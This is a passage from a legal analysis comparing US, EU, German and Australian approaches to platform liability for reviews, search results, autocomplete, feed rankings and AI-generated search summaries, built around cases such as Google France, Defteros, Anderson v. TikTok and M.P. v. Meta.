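The test is least stable when a service encourages unlawful content without changing it. EZ Lynk ran a kind of app store for software that modifies cars, including programs that defeat emission controls. Goldman (2025), in *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, reports that the Second Circuit let the US government's case against EZ Lynk proceed in August 2025 because the company had allegedly recruited makers of such programs and worked with them before launch. Goldman objects that every app store works with developers to make their apps run properly. The programs would have been just as unlawful without EZ Lynk's help, so the test of whether a service caused the unlawfulness had become, at least in part, a test of whether it helped.

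### Knowledge or control

The European test comes from *Google France* (2010), in which the Court of Justice had to decide whether Google was merely a host of the advertisements it showed. Advertisers selling imitation Louis Vuitton goods had paid Google to show their ads to people who searched for the brand, and the keywords they could choose included "imitation" and "copy". The preamble to the EU's 2000 directive describes services exempt from liability as "of a mere technical, automatic and passive nature". The court derived from this phrase the rule that a service loses its exemption if it plays an active role that gives it knowledge of the stored data or control over them.

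Charging for the service and setting the payment terms did not make Google's role active. Nor did a match between an advertiser's keyword and what someone typed. But the Court told the French judges to consider any part Google had played in drafting the message beside the link or choosing the keywords.

*L'Oréal v. eBay* (2011) applied the condition to a marketplace. eBay would have an active role if it helped sellers by "optimising the presentation" of their offers or by promoting them. The Court also said that, in a claim for damages, a host's awareness of illegality should be judged by what "a diligent economic operator" should have recognized from the facts the host knew.

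Unlike *Roommates*, these judgments do not require the operator's help to be connected to the illegality. Suppose a marketplace rewrites a seller's listing to make it more attractive and leaves in the seller's false remark about a competitor. In Europe, the marketplace might lose its exemption because of the rewriting. An American judge would probably regard the rewriting as ordinary editing, because the false remark was already in the listing.

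The Court's 2021 judgment in *YouTube and Cyando* made knowledge central to the test again. The case joined two German copyright disputes, one between a music producer and YouTube, the other between the publisher Elsevier and the operator of a file-hosting service. The Court held that a platform loses the exemption only if it knows of specific illegal acts or content. It does not acquire such knowledge by indexing uploads automatically, offering a search function or recommending videos based on a user's profile. Using software to detect infringing videos does not make its role active either.

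It is not obvious how this fits with *eBay*, since recommending a video promotes it. One way to reconcile the two is that eBay was helping particular sellers to sell particular goods, while YouTube's software treats every upload by the same rules. A marketplace whose software automatically rewrites every listing would be a difficult case between the two. No employee knows what any listing contains, but the marketplace has decided how the software writes. The Court's formula joins knowledge and control with "or", which suggests that control is enough, but its reasoning in *YouTube* is mostly about knowledge.

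Under the preamble to the Digital Services Act, the liability exemptions do not cover information that comes from the service itself and not from a user, including anything developed under the service's editorial responsibility. A court would still have to decide how much rewriting turns the seller's listing into the marketplace's.

### Appearance

German judges consider the question from the reader's point of view. In 2009 the Federal Court of Justice ruled on Chefkoch, a site whose users submit recipes and photographs. Some of the photographs came from a rival cookery site without permission. Chefkoch's staff checked recipes before publishing them, and the company marked them with its emblem, a chef's hat, and obtained broad rights to reuse them. The court held that Chefkoch had adopted the pictures and was liable for them as its own, even though visitors could tell that users had sent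 them in. Adoption therefore depends on whether the site appears to take responsibility for the content, not on who readers think wrote it. This is close to Goffman's idea of a principal.

The same court extended the notion of adoption in 2017. A patient had written on a hospital review site that a clinic's staff could not cope with a life-threatening complication. After the clinic complained, the operator changed the review without consulting the patient, told the clinic what it had changed and refused to make further changes. The court held that the operator had adopted the review by deciding on its own which statements would stay, even though an ordinary visitor to the page saw only a patient's review. The result partly revives the problem in Prodigy, since an operator that edits in response to a complaint can end up worse off than one that only passes the complaint on.

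EU trade mark law raises a similar question about marketplaces that display other sellers' goods. In the 2011 eBay case, the Court of Justice held that a marketplace does not itself "use" the trade marks in its sellers' offers. In *Louboutin v. Amazon* (2022), it held that Amazon might. The designer Christian Louboutin owns a trade mark in red soles, and third parties were offering red-soled shoes on Amazon without his consent. Amazon shows its own goods and other sellers' goods in a uniform format with its logo on both, and it stores and ships products for the sellers. The Court held that Amazon is using the mark if these practices lead a reasonably observant visitor to connect it with Amazon's own services, for instance by believing that Amazon itself sells the shoes. It left courts in Luxembourg and Brussels to apply this test to the facts.

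An operator has more control over appearance than over anything else these tests measure. By altering a heading or moving a logo, it can change the impression of who is speaking without changing the content. A rule based on impressions works well for a shopper who wants to know who is bound by a sale, but less well for someone the content defames, because readers may believe an accusation regardless of who seems to be making it.

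### Who pressed the button

Copyright law needed its own test because anyone who makes an unauthorized copy can be liable without fault, and computers on the internet copy everything they handle. Dennis Erlich, a former Scientology minister turned critic, posted works by the church's founder to an online discussion group. His messages passed through a small bulletin board and then through Netcom, which linked the board to the internet and stored copies on its computers for several days. In *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom* (1995), a federal judge in California held that Netcom was not a direct infringer. He wrote that direct infringement requires "some element of volition or causation", which is missing when someone else merely uses the defendant's system to make a copy. He compared Netcom to the owner of a photocopier that the public can use. If Netcom had known of Erlich's infringement,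 it could still be liable for contributing to it, and the judge left that claim for trial.

The Second Circuit took the idea further in 2008, in a case brought by Cartoon Network and other programme owners against the cable company Cablevision. Cablevision planned a video recorder that customers would operate from home. When a customer chose a programme and pressed record, the company's equipment would make and store a separate copy for that customer. The court held that the customer made the copy. It distinguished asking a human employee to copy something, where the employee acts, from giving a command to a system that carries it out automatically.

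Roommate had made much the same argument, that its users took the last step before a profile appeared. The Ninth Circuit replied that a projectionist may push the last button before a film starts, but that doesn't make him the sole producer of the film. The two rulings, from the same year, are consistent only because the legal questions differ. Section 230 allows several parties to be responsible for one piece of content "in part", whereas a court deciding direct infringement must identify who did the copying, knowing that other rules can reach those who helped.

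Cablevision's customers could record only what Cablevision carried, but the court did not think this say over what people copied was enough to make the company the maker of the copies. The Supreme Court reached a different result in *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014). Aereo let subscribers watch broadcast television over the internet through thousands of tiny antennas, each of which served one subscriber at a time and did nothing until that subscriber picked a programme. The majority held that Aereo itself performed the programmes, largely because it resembled the cable companies that Congress had meant to cover. Justice Scalia dissented on the ground that the subscriber chose the programme. He contrasted a copy shop, where customers bring or select what they copy, with a video-on-demand service, which chooses the films it offers. Under his version of the test, responsibility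 depends on who selected the content as well as who pressed the button.

### A fraud badge made from 40 reviews

A hypothetical website publishes customer reviews of removal firms. One firm has 40 reviews. Eighteen customers complain that the van came late, 12 that the bill was higher than the quote, and three that the firm kept a deposit after a cancellation. The other seven are satisfied. Nobody mentions fraud. The site's software reads the reviews and puts a "fraud risk: high" badge on the firm's page. Every review is true, but the firm has defrauded nobody, since its contract allowed it to keep deposits when customers cancelled late. The firm loses bookings and sues the site.

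In the United States, the site would begin with the Ninth Circuit's *Douglas Kimzey v. Yelp!* (2016). Kimzey, a locksmith, had received a one-star review and argued that the rating was Yelp's own statement because Yelp had designed the stars. The court called the star rating a "neutral tool" that reduced what users had supplied to a single figure, and it rejected the idea that a publisher creates content merely by transforming it. The badge also reduces what users wrote to a single result. But each Yelp reviewer had chosen a number of stars, and the rating added no defamatory meaning to their words. No reviewer of the removal firm had said whether it was fraudulent, so the badge supplies all of the defamatory meaning, as the missing "not" did in Kozinski's example.

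In September 2025, a federal trial judge in California ruled on a badge in *Niedziela v. Viator*, a case Goldman describes. A tree branch had fallen on a woman during a tour she booked through Viator, which had given the tour a "Badge of Excellence". The judge treated the stars in *Kimzey* as pure aggregation but the badge as Viator's own evaluation, even if it used objective criteria such as mobile booking, because Viator had decided that those criteria mattered. The ruling came early in the case and rested on the woman's allegations, and Goldman is scornful of the judge's phrase "neutral aggregation tool". On the same reasoning, the removal site would be responsible for the badge but shielded for the 40 reviews underneath it.

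The firm might still lose. The Ninth Circuit also doubted that a one-star rating could be defamatory, since other courts had treated ratings as opinion, and the site could argue that "high" is opinion too. That would be a defence to the claim, but the badge would still be the site's own statement.

A European court would treat the site as the host of the reviews and then have to classify the badge. The site could argue that nobody on its staff had read the reviews or seen the badge, and that its software processed every firm in the same way, much as YouTube's does. If the court agreed, the site would keep its exemption until the firm complained. The firm would reply that the site chose the label, the threshold and the software, which is more control than Google would have had by helping to draft an advertisement. The preamble to the Digital Services Act favours the firm, because no user asked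 the site to store the words "fraud risk: high". The site's best answer is that the badge only presents the reviews, but that answer is weak when none of the reviews contains the accusation.

Adoption depends on how the site presents the statement. A badge in the site's colours, next to the firm's name and with no source given, looks like the site's own judgment. If the same badge appeared in a box headed "What customers report", with links to the reviews, many readers would take it for the customers' verdict, though no customer reached it. A court that went by appearance alone would let the site escape responsibility by misleading its readers about where the accusation came from.

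Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided a similar case in 2020, brought by the operator of a fitness studio against Yelp. Yelp's software automatically sorts reviews into recommended and not recommended, and counts only the recommended ones in the overall score. The court ruled for Yelp because it treated the sorting as covered by Yelp's own freedom of opinion, whereas the other court protected Yelp's rating because it came from users.

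No court would apply the copyright test directly to a defamation claim, but its result here would depend on who started the process. If the software goes through all the firms every night, the site has started it and no outsider is involved. If the badge appears only when a visitor clicks a button, then on a narrow reading of *Cablevision* the visitor has made it. That would be odd, because a person recording a cartoon knows which cartoon it will be, while the visitor has asked a general question and has no idea that the answer will be "fraud". Scalia's version of the test avoids this result because the visitor did not choose what came out.

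| Test | What it measures | Badge posted overnight in the site's colours | Badge produced when a visitor clicks "What customers report" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material contribution | Cause of the unlawfulness | The site's | The site's |
| Active role | Knowledge or control | The site's if control is enough; hosted until a complaint if the court insists on knowledge | The same |
| Adoption | Appearance | The site's | Probably the customers' |
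| Volitional conduct | Initiation | The site's | The visitor's on a narrow reading, the site's on Scalia's |

### Systems whose output nobody foresees

The site's managers could have foreseen that some firms would get a badge and that some badges would be wrong, but they did not foresee this badge on this firm. Similarly, operators of most generative systems know what kind of output to expect but do not know any particular output until somebody sees it.

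A test of specific knowledge suits such systems badly. The operator would always be ignorant at first and would become responsible only after a complaint. That works tolerably for a badge that stays on a page, where the firm can find it and the site can remove it. But if the software writes a new sentence for each visitor, the firm may never see the sentence and there may be nothing left to remove. A test of initiation does little better. Almost every request to such a system comes from a user, so a court that considered only who made the request would usually blame the user, who knew least about what would follow.

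The appearance test is stronger. An operator cannot predict each output, but it decides whose name appears on all of them, and a person who relies on what a company seemed to promise can fairly expect the company to be held to it. The test's weakness is that changing a heading can shift responsibility while the firm's loss stays the same, as in the "What customers report" box.

The cause test works best when nobody foresaw the statement, at least for deciding whose statement it is. A judge can compare the 40 reviews with the badge and see that the accusation appears only in the badge, without proof of what the managers knew. The court in *Henderson* already took this approach. It did not require anyone at Public Data to have known about McBride or his dropped charges. It was enough that the company's process allegedly turned accurate records into an inaccurate report. What the managers should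 have foreseen still matters later, when the court asks whether they were negligent. Villanueva (2026), in *Section 230 After '@Grok Is This True?'*, also finds *Henderson* more instructive than *Dyroff* for a chatbot that passes judgment on other people's posts, though he notes that no court has yet set a clear rule.

Operators have a serious reply, because the Ninth Circuit told websites that they would be safe if they neither encouraged nor required illegal content, and that judges should resolve close cases in favour of immunity. The removal site did neither, and its operator would much prefer its badges to be accurate. But the court gave that assurance about what users type into a website, and no user typed "fraud" into the removal site. The court was concerned that a site might have to answer for failing to catch other people's wrongs.

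The comparison has two limits. It can rule out the reviewers as the source of the accusation, but it can't settle whether the site or the company that built its software should be held responsible for it. It also requires a known set of sources. A judge can read forty reviews, but when a model answers from its training alone, there is no such list to check, and the judge may be able to establish only that nobody can find an earlier source.

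## Selection: search results and recommendations

The fraud badge was a statement that no reviewer had made. Search engines and video apps often make no statement of their own, and their operators only decide which of other people's pages or videos appear, and in what order. That decision can still harm people. An accusation does little damage on the ninth page of search results, but at the top of the first page it may lose someone their job. Courts in Germany, Australia and the United States have mostly held that choosing and ordering other people's material does not make the chooser its speaker, but they disagree about whether the choice can be the chooser's own statement or act.

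### Lists of links

In *Google LLC v Defteros* (2022), the High Court of Australia adopted an undisputed description of web search. A crawler program visits web pages and collects their content, and an indexing program lists the words on each page. When someone types a query, a ranking program compares it with the index and orders the pages using signals such as how often the search words appear on a page, how many other pages link to it, how recent it is, and the searcher's location and search history. No employee sees the list before the searcher does, and the software cannot determine whether a page is true or defamatory.

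American judges dismiss most claims over search results and recommendations under Section 230. Goldman describes an Illinois ruling from October 2025, *Byrd v. Google*. The judge held that Google was not the publisher of articles about the plaintiff merely because they came up in searches for him. Germany and Australia have no Section 230, so judges there had to reach a similar result through their own reasoning.

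In the German case, two people who worked in IT services sued Google because searches led to pages on which other internet users abused them. They wanted Google to stop showing the links, install a filter against new ones, identify the people who wrote the pages and pay damages. The Federal Court of Justice (BGH) rejected all of these claims in February 2018. It held that Google was not a direct interferer, because other people had put the pages online and Google did not adopt them merely by indexing them.

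Google could still be an indirect interferer, but the judges made a search engine's duty to check lighter than a blog host's. A search engine normally has no legal relationship with the authors it lists, so it hears only from the person complaining. Under a strict duty, it would tend to delete whenever it was in doubt. It can also delete only links, so one disputed sentence would remove a whole page from the results.

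The court therefore required a search engine to act only after specific notice of a violation that is obvious at first glance. Its examples included child pornography, calls for violence, obvious mistaken identity, and a final judgment against the author. The insults in this case were harsh, but they concerned the plaintiffs' alleged role in an internet forum, so Google could not easily tell whether they were unlawful. According to the German broadcaster DW, the presiding judge said that a general duty to inspect content would call the business model of search engines into question. In 2020 the court dropped the obviousness requirement for delisting requests under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect three months after the 2018 judgment.

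Australian defamation law starts from a much wider idea of publication. Anyone who takes part to any extent in communicating defamatory matter is its publisher, regardless of what they knew. In 2021 the High Court applied this rule to media companies that invited readers' comments on their Facebook pages, and held that the companies had published the comments.

George Defteros, a Melbourne criminal lawyer, found in 2016 that a search for his name produced a link to a 2004 article in *The Age* headed "Underworld loses valued friend at court". The article had appeared the day after he was charged with conspiracy to murder, and prosecutors withdrew the charges in 2005. He asked Google to remove the link and sued when it did not. The trial judge awarded him A$40,000, comparing Google to a librarian who fetches a book and hands it over with a bookmark at the right page.

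The High Court reversed by five votes to two. Chief Justice Kiefel and Justice Gleeson reasoned that a link shows that a text exists and where to find it, but does not communicate the text. In their comparison, a person who escorts a stranger to a shop that sells a magazine has not published what is in the magazine. Google had no part in writing the article or putting it on the newspaper's site. The two judges also thought Defteros's complaint was irrelevant to whether Google had published the article, since a notice cannot turn a reference into a publication. In Germany, by contrast, a search engine must act on a complaint about an obvious violation.

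Justice Gageler agreed with them but thought the point open to argument, because a link also takes the reader to the text. He accepted that Google might be a publisher if the words around a link enticed people to click. He cited an English case of 1894 in which the court treated a man who sat pointing at a placard as a publisher of what it said. But he considered an ordinary search result only "a designedly helpful answer to a user-initiated inquiry". Justice Keane dissented because Google had designed its engine to bring readers almost instantly to pages like this one, and the engine had worked as intended.

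Keane's account of the engine is accurate, but his conclusion would make Google the publisher of nearly everything it can find. The majority avoided this by relying on the fact that the searcher types the query and decides to click. A viewer does neither when an app plays a video they did not ask for.

### Suggested words

In April 2009 Google began suggesting completions for users' queries as they typed. In May 2010 R.S., the founder of a German company that sold cosmetics and food supplements, typed in his name and saw two suggestions, one pairing it with "Scientology" and another with "fraud". He said he had no connection with either and that no search result linked him to them. He and the company sued Google.

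The courts in Cologne dismissed the case because they thought users would take the suggestions to mean only that other people had typed these words, or that the words appeared together on some page, which was true. The Federal Court of Justice disagreed in *Google "Autocomplete"* (2013). Google offers the combinations that people have typed most often because they are likely to be useful, so users expect a real connection between the words. On this view, the suggestions amounted to statements that R.S. had something to do with Scientology or fraud.

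The court also held that Google had made this statement itself, because Google's program, rather than a third party, had analysed what users typed and combined the words. The suggestions were therefore Google's "own" content, and the safe harbour for hosts did not apply. Austria's Supreme Court took the same view in 2016, reasoning that an operator must answer for an algorithm it developed.

The German court found that Google could be at fault for a harmful suggestion only if it had failed to take precautions. Writing and running the software was lawful business, and a damaging combination appeared only because of how users had behaved. The court thought it unreasonable to make Google check all suggestions in advance. Google's duty began when it learned of the violation, and from then on it also had to prevent similar ones. The court sent the case back to Cologne to decide whether Google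 had broken that duty.

Google therefore had much the same defence for its own words as for other people's pages, except that the 2013 judgment did not require the violation to be obvious. The ruling shows that a court can call a machine's output the operator's own without making the operator liable from the moment it appears. This approach also suits systems with outputs their operators cannot foresee better than a rule that makes liability depend entirely on who wrote the words.

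The same court treated the list of links as other people's content and the suggestions as Google's, although software produced both from what other people had written. The links lead to pages on which somebody had made the offending remarks. A user who types a man's name and "fraud", however, may only be asking whether the rumours are true, and Google's suggestion turned many such questions into a hint that they are. WILMap's *Google Autocomplete, VI ZR 269/12*, a summary in a Stanford database of cases on intermediary liability, describes this as creating new data from users' behaviour. Selection can therefore produce a new statement when the selected pieces were not statements or did not belong together.

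An American court has been more lenient. Colin O'Kroley searched for his name and found a snippet from a law digest in which the words "indecency with a child", from an unrelated case, ran into the title of his lawsuit. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), the Sixth Circuit held that Section 230 protected Google, which had only made automated editorial changes such as removing spaces and altering the font. The decision is hard to reconcile with Chief Judge Kozinski's example of an editor who loses protection by removing the word "not", because in both cases a cut in someone else's text produced the accusation.

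German trade mark law also treats some lists of results as the operator's own communication. In *ORTLIEB* (2018), the bag maker Ortlieb sued Amazon over the results of the search box on its shopping site. Another panel of the Federal Court of Justice held that a site's operator uses a trade mark in its own commercial communication when its software picks the results by analysing customers' behaviour and the sellers have no influence on the list. The sellers supplied the products, but only the operator could have decided which ones to show to someone who typed "Ortlieb".

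### How a feed ranks posts

A feed, such as Facebook's News Feed or TikTok's For You Page, usually starts without a query. When a user opens the app, software gathers the posts it could show and estimates how likely the user is to like, comment on, share or finish watching each one, based on what the user and similar people have done before. It multiplies each probability by a weight the company has set, adds the results for each post and sorts the posts by their totals. Further rules may remove banned material or break up a run of similar posts. Companies differ in the details and keep many of them secret.

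Suppose a company's software weights a like at 1, a comment at 5 and a share at 10. It predicts that a user has a 10% chance of liking a photograph of a new footbridge, a 1% chance of commenting and a 0.5% chance of sharing it. The photograph scores 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05, or 0.20. For a post that falsely accuses a local baker of poisoning dogs, the predictions are 4%, 6% and 3%, and the score is 0.04 + 0.30 + 0.30, or 0.64. The user is less likely to like the accusation, but it ranks above the photograph because the user is more likely to comment on it or share it.

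Suppose also that the accusation is a candidate for 10,000 people's feeds. If the app showed the newest posts first, 10% of them would scroll far enough to see it. If it ranks posts by score, the accusation is near the top and 90% see it. In both cases, 3% of viewers share it, and each share makes it a candidate for 200 more feeds.

| | Newest first | Ranked by score |
|---|---|---|
| Viewers in the first 10,000 feeds | 1,000 | 9,000 |
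| Shares | 30 | 270 |
| Further feeds it could appear in | 6,000 | 54,000 |
| Further viewers | 600 | 48,600 |
| **Total viewers** | **1,600** | **57,600** |

Ranking made each person nine times as likely to see the post, but after one round of sharing it had 36 times as many viewers. A user wrote the post, and its words were the same in both columns. The company had never heard of the baker, but it had chosen to count a share ten times as much as a like, and posts that make people angry do well under that rule. Walker (2026) cites the criticism that such systems nudge users toward radical politics or conspiracy theories when these hold attention better than neutral material.

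The American test of material contribution favours the company here. The accusation is defamatory because of what the user wrote, and a larger audience only increases the damage. Courts have also treated such ranking software as a neutral tool. For some harms, the content is harder to separate from its selection, because the software determines who sees a video, and one that is merely stupid for an adult to watch may be deadly for a child.

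### Terrorist posts and two Supreme Court cases

American victims of Hamas attacks in Israel and their families sued Facebook, alleging that it had helped the group. They argued that Facebook had done more than publish what Hamas posted, because its software had shown the posts to people likely to sympathize and had suggested like-minded friends and groups. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), the Second Circuit held that Section 230 barred the claims. The majority reasoned that arranging and distributing other people's material always creates connections between speakers and audiences, and called this "an essential result of publishing". It also found that Facebook did not become the creator of the posts by using an algorithm to display them, even to people who had not looked for them.

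Chief Judge Katzmann dissented in part. He accepted that Facebook was the publisher of its users' posts, but thought it had a separate role when it analysed information about its users and sent them messages based on the analysis, such as a suggestion to befriend a certain person. No user had written those messages, and he would have denied Section 230 protection for them.

The Supreme Court agreed to consider recommendations in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023). The family of Nohemi Gonzalez, an American student whom Islamic State gunmen killed in Paris in 2015, argued that YouTube had recommended the group's videos. The Ninth Circuit had held that Section 230 barred most of the case. On the day it decided *Gonzalez*, the Supreme Court also ruled unanimously in *Twitter v. Taamneh* that plaintiffs with very similar allegations had no claim under the anti-terrorism law, because the platforms had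 not knowingly given substantial help to the attack in that case. The *Gonzalez* complaint seemed to fail for the same reason, so the Court vacated the Ninth Circuit's decision without deciding whether Section 230 protected Google. Justice Thomas's opinion in *Taamneh* described recommendation algorithms as part of a platform's infrastructure, which matches any kind of content with the users most likely to view it.

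### The symmetry argument

A case brought by an industry group for the platforms strengthened the argument that a recommendation is the platform's own speech. Florida and Texas passed laws in 2021 that limited how large platforms could remove, rank or label posts, and the group, NetChoice, sued to stop them. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. Justice Kagan, writing for the majority, also explained that the First Amendment protects feeds such as Facebook's. She reasoned that a platform that removes some posts and ranks the rest is making a compilation, much as a newspaper does, and that the compilation is the platform's own expression even though other people wrote the posts.

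Eight weeks later came the Third Circuit's *Anderson v. TikTok, Inc* (2024). According to the complaint, TikTok's algorithm put a "Blackout Challenge" video on the For You Page of Nylah Anderson, who was ten. The challenge encouraged people to film themselves choking until they passed out. Nylah tried it and died. Her mother alleged that TikTok knew that the videos were reaching children and that several children had already died. The trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230. Judge Shwartz, writing for the appeals court, revived the claims about the recommendation with an argument that has four premises:

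1. A platform that decides which posts to include in a feed and how to arrange them engages in expression of its own, which the First Amendment protects.
2. TikTok's For You Page is a feed of this kind.
3. If the feed is the platform's own speech under the First Amendment, it is the platform's own speech under Section 230 as well.
4. Nylah's mother is suing over the recommendation, and not over the video as such.

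Since Section 230 covers only information that comes from another provider, it follows that the shield does not apply.

The premise about expression rests on the reasoning in *Moody*, but the Justices disagreed about how much of that reasoning was binding. According to *Anderson, Algorithms, and Section 230 After NetChoice*, an article from George Mason University's law review, Justices Alito, Thomas and Gorsuch regarded Kagan's analysis as commentary that does not bind lower courts. The majority also declined to address algorithms that respond only to how users behave online. In a separate opinion, Justice Barrett doubted that software expresses anything when it simply gives people whatever they will probably like, and she had the same doubt about a platform that lets an AI system decide which posts are hateful.

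TikTok could have argued that its feed was of this purely responsive kind. Instead it conceded that the complaint described an algorithm "indistinguishable" from the ones in *Moody*, and the Third Circuit relied on the concession. The complaint also said that the software took account of age and other demographics as well as online behaviour. Another platform could contest the point. Oddly, a company that ranks purely by predicted engagement would then have the weakest claim to First Amendment protection and the strongest claim to Section 230 immunity. A company that pushes violent videos down because its guidelines discourage them would be expressing a view, and could lose that immunity for the feed. This is close to the rule of *Stratton Oakmont*, which Congress wanted to abolish, and the George Mason article discusses it as a new moderator's dilemma.

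The hardest step in the argument is the one from the Constitution to the statute. If an editor receives 300 letters and prints 12, her choice expresses a view about what readers ought to hear, and no state could force her to print a thirteenth. The 12 letters are still the words of the people who wrote them. The First Amendment protects many activities that involve no authorship, and in *Smith v. California* it protected a bookseller who had written none of his stock. So a feed can be protected expression even though every video in it is "information provided by another".

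Publishers choose what to publish, and Congress meant Section 230 to protect services that did the same, as Prodigy did. If selecting posts made them the service's own speech, the statute would protect only services that select nothing.

The comparison with a newspaper's letters page helps platforms only a little. Choosing a letter does not make a newspaper its author, but a printed newspaper is still liable if it chooses to publish a defamatory one. Online services escape that liability because of Section 230. The Third Circuit quoted Justice Thomas's complaint that platforms take full responsibility for their sites when they want constitutional protection and disclaim it when somebody sues them. That is a fair description, but Congress created this asymmetry on purpose when it decided that a service could edit other people's material without being liable for it.

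Tom McBrien of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a group that supports holding platforms accountable, called the outcome correct but the First Amendment reasoning questionable (*In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning*, 2024). Goldman's *Bonkers Opinion Repeals Section 230 In the Third Circuit* attacked both. The Third Circuit acknowledged that its decision might depart from earlier ones in several other circuits, including *Force* and *Dyroff*, and might be in tension with one of its own.

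### A bookseller's knowledge

Judge Matey agreed that the mother's claims over the recommendation should go forward, but he wrote separately to warn against mixing the constitutional and statutory meanings of "speech". He started from the common law, under which telegraph companies were ordinarily not liable for the messages they carried but could be if they knew a message was harmful. *Cubby* and *Stratton Oakmont* both distinguished publishers from distributors, and he thought Congress had used the word "publisher" in the same sense. He therefore concluded that *Zeran* was wrong to treat distributors as publishers.

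On his reading, TikTok is not liable merely for hosting users' Blackout Challenge videos. The mother can sue TikTok for continuing to host them once it knew children were dying, and for its targeted recommendations of videos it knew could be harmful. Whether TikTok is liable for either under Pennsylvania law is a separate question.

This approach fits the facts better than the symmetry argument, because the serious allegation against TikTok is that it knew about the videos. It also avoids the moderator's dilemma, since a company with guidelines is no worse off than one without. Its drawback is excessive deletion, which worried the judges in *Zeran* and led the German judges to limit a search engine's duty. Shwartz's opinion left open whether Section 230 protects distributors.

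The Third Circuit also limited its ruling to videos that a user had not asked for. The majority wrote that TikTok might have looked more like a repository of other people's content if Nylah had found the video by searching the platform. Like Gageler in *Defteros*, the court gave weight to the user's request.

### The Charleston case

The Fourth Circuit reached the opposite result in *M.P. v. Meta Platforms Inc* (2025). In June 2015 Dylann Roof murdered nine people at a historically Black church in Charleston, South Carolina. M.P., whose father was one of the victims, sued Facebook. She alleged that Roof's radicalization began in 2012, when a Google search led him to a white nationalist website, and that Facebook's algorithm then showed him racist material and recommended extremist groups because such content keeps people engaged. She argued that the algorithm was a defective product, as many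 plaintiffs in suits over addictive feeds have done.

Judge Keenan held for the majority that Section 230 barred the claims. M.P. could not show that the algorithm was dangerous without showing that it favoured one type of content over another, so her claims depended on what other people had posted. Newspaper editors also choose front-page stories partly to sell papers, and a newspaper "does not cease to be a publisher" because it wants readers' attention. In the majority's view, Facebook did not change the nature of the job by automating it. The court added that M.P. would have lost even without Section 230, because she had not plausibly linked Roof's use of Facebook to the murders.

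Judge Rushing agreed with the majority about the posts in Roof's feed but not about Facebook's "Groups You Should Join" feature. She distinguished the recommendation implicit in any decision to feature something from text that the platform writes and addresses to the user, as Facebook did with the words "You Should Join". Facebook's software based the suggestions on users' behaviour, but in her view the source of the input did not determine whose output it was. The majority replied that M.P. had never alleged that Roof saw those words or joined a group because of them, and it expressed no opinion on whether Section 230 covers the feature.

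In *Section 230 Still Works in the Fourth Circuit (For Now)*, Goldman called the decision "a temporary rally in the long-term decline" of the statute. He noted that TikTok had dropped its appeal to the Supreme Court in *Anderson*. On 6 October 2025, the Court refused to hear M.P.'s appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Rejects Bid to Sue Meta Over Church Shooting* (2025). The Court therefore did not settle the disagreement between the two circuits in either case.

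The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court with the most platforms in its territory, has since sided with the Fourth in *Doe v. Meta* (a different case from the trafficking suit *Doe v. Facebook*). Forster, Parker and colleagues (2026) report that the plaintiffs objected to how Facebook's algorithms promoted or downplayed users' posts, and that the court treated this as publishing under its precedents. Judge Berzon, joined by Judge Fletcher, agreed only because those precedents bound her, and wrote that they had expanded Section 230 too far.

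### "The post is ours" and "the recommendation is ours"

Attributing a recommendation to the platform does not attribute the recommended post to it. The baker in the ranking example wants somebody to answer for the accusation that he poisons dogs. If a court holds that the recommendation was the company's own statement, that statement was roughly "this will interest you", which may well be true and is not about the baker. Google's suggestions about R.S. were different because they conveyed something about him. For a defamation claim against the company in the United States, the baker needs a court to treat the post itself as the company's, and none of the judges in *Force*, *Anderson* or *M.P.* went that far. In the European Union, he could instead notify the company. It would not normally lose the safe harbour by ranking the post, but it could by failing to remove the post after a clear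 notice.

Nylah's mother is in a different position because she objects to the delivery of a dangerous video to a ten-year-old. A stranger supplied the content, but TikTok's system chose to show it to Nylah. That choice was TikTok's conduct whether or not it was also speech, so the First Amendment is largely irrelevant. But Section 230 may still cover the conduct, because choosing an audience is part of publishing and the danger came from the video's content. That depends on how broadly a court reads "publisher", and most appeals courts that have ruled on the question read it broadly.

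Legal scholars disagree about how plaintiffs should get around that reading. The Regulatory Review's *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms* summarizes several proposals. Max Del Real thinks plaintiffs have a better chance arguing that the platform materially contributed to the content than denying that it acted as a publisher. That argument works well for explicit text such as "Groups You Should Join", but less well for a feed, where the software matches finished videos with viewers without altering the videos. Alan Rozenshtein finds the statute deeply ambiguous and suggests that narrower readings would prompt Congress to clarify what it wants. Such readings would expose platforms to suits until Congress responded, which might take years.

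Rushing's distinction between implicit and explicit recommendations is easier for a judge to apply, since it depends on whether the platform put anything into words. But companies could exploit it. If Facebook deleted the words "You Should Join" and displayed the same groups in the same place, users would get nearly the same message, and the company would have a better defence. The distinction works more reliably when a service adds words. If the app shows the post about the baker under the heading "Recommended for you", the accusation is still only the user's, but if its software reads the post and writes the heading "Local baker poisons dogs", the service has made the accusation itself.

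## Synthesis: AI summaries of other people's pages

Google goes further than software that adds a heading to a user's post. Above the links for many searches, it shows an AI Overview, a short text that a language model composes from several web pages. In 2026, two German regional courts ruled on these texts four days apart. One held that they were Google's own content, and the other that they were only a new way of displaying what others had published. Whether the two courts actually disagree depends on how an AI Overview is produced and how it can come to include a claim that nobody published.

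### From query to summary

As in an ordinary search, the system looks up the query in an index and picks out pages, or passages from pages, that seem relevant. It passes these, along with the query and the company's instructions for summarizing, to a language model, a program that has learned from a very large amount of text which words tend to follow which. The model writes the summary in small pieces, each time choosing a likely continuation of everything it has received and written so far. Software attaches links to parts of the text.

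According to LG München I (2026), the Munich judgment, German users who click a link symbol see a box of search results that may be relevant as references for that part of the text or for a deeper search. A linked page may therefore not contain the claim. According to LG Berlin II (2026), the Berlin judgment, Google's system composes a new text for every query, so the same question may produce different answers.

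A claim that appears on none of the source pages can enter a summary at several points. The search may return a page about a company with a similar name, or a page that matches only half of the query. The model receives all the passages together and may attach a remark about one company to another. It may also fill a gap with something that its training makes plausible. The query can bias the answer too, because typing a company's name and "scam" suggests a connection that the summary may begin by confirming. Finally, the software may link a sentence to a page that covers the same subject but doesn't support the claim, which makes the claim look supported.

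### The publisher and the subscription traps

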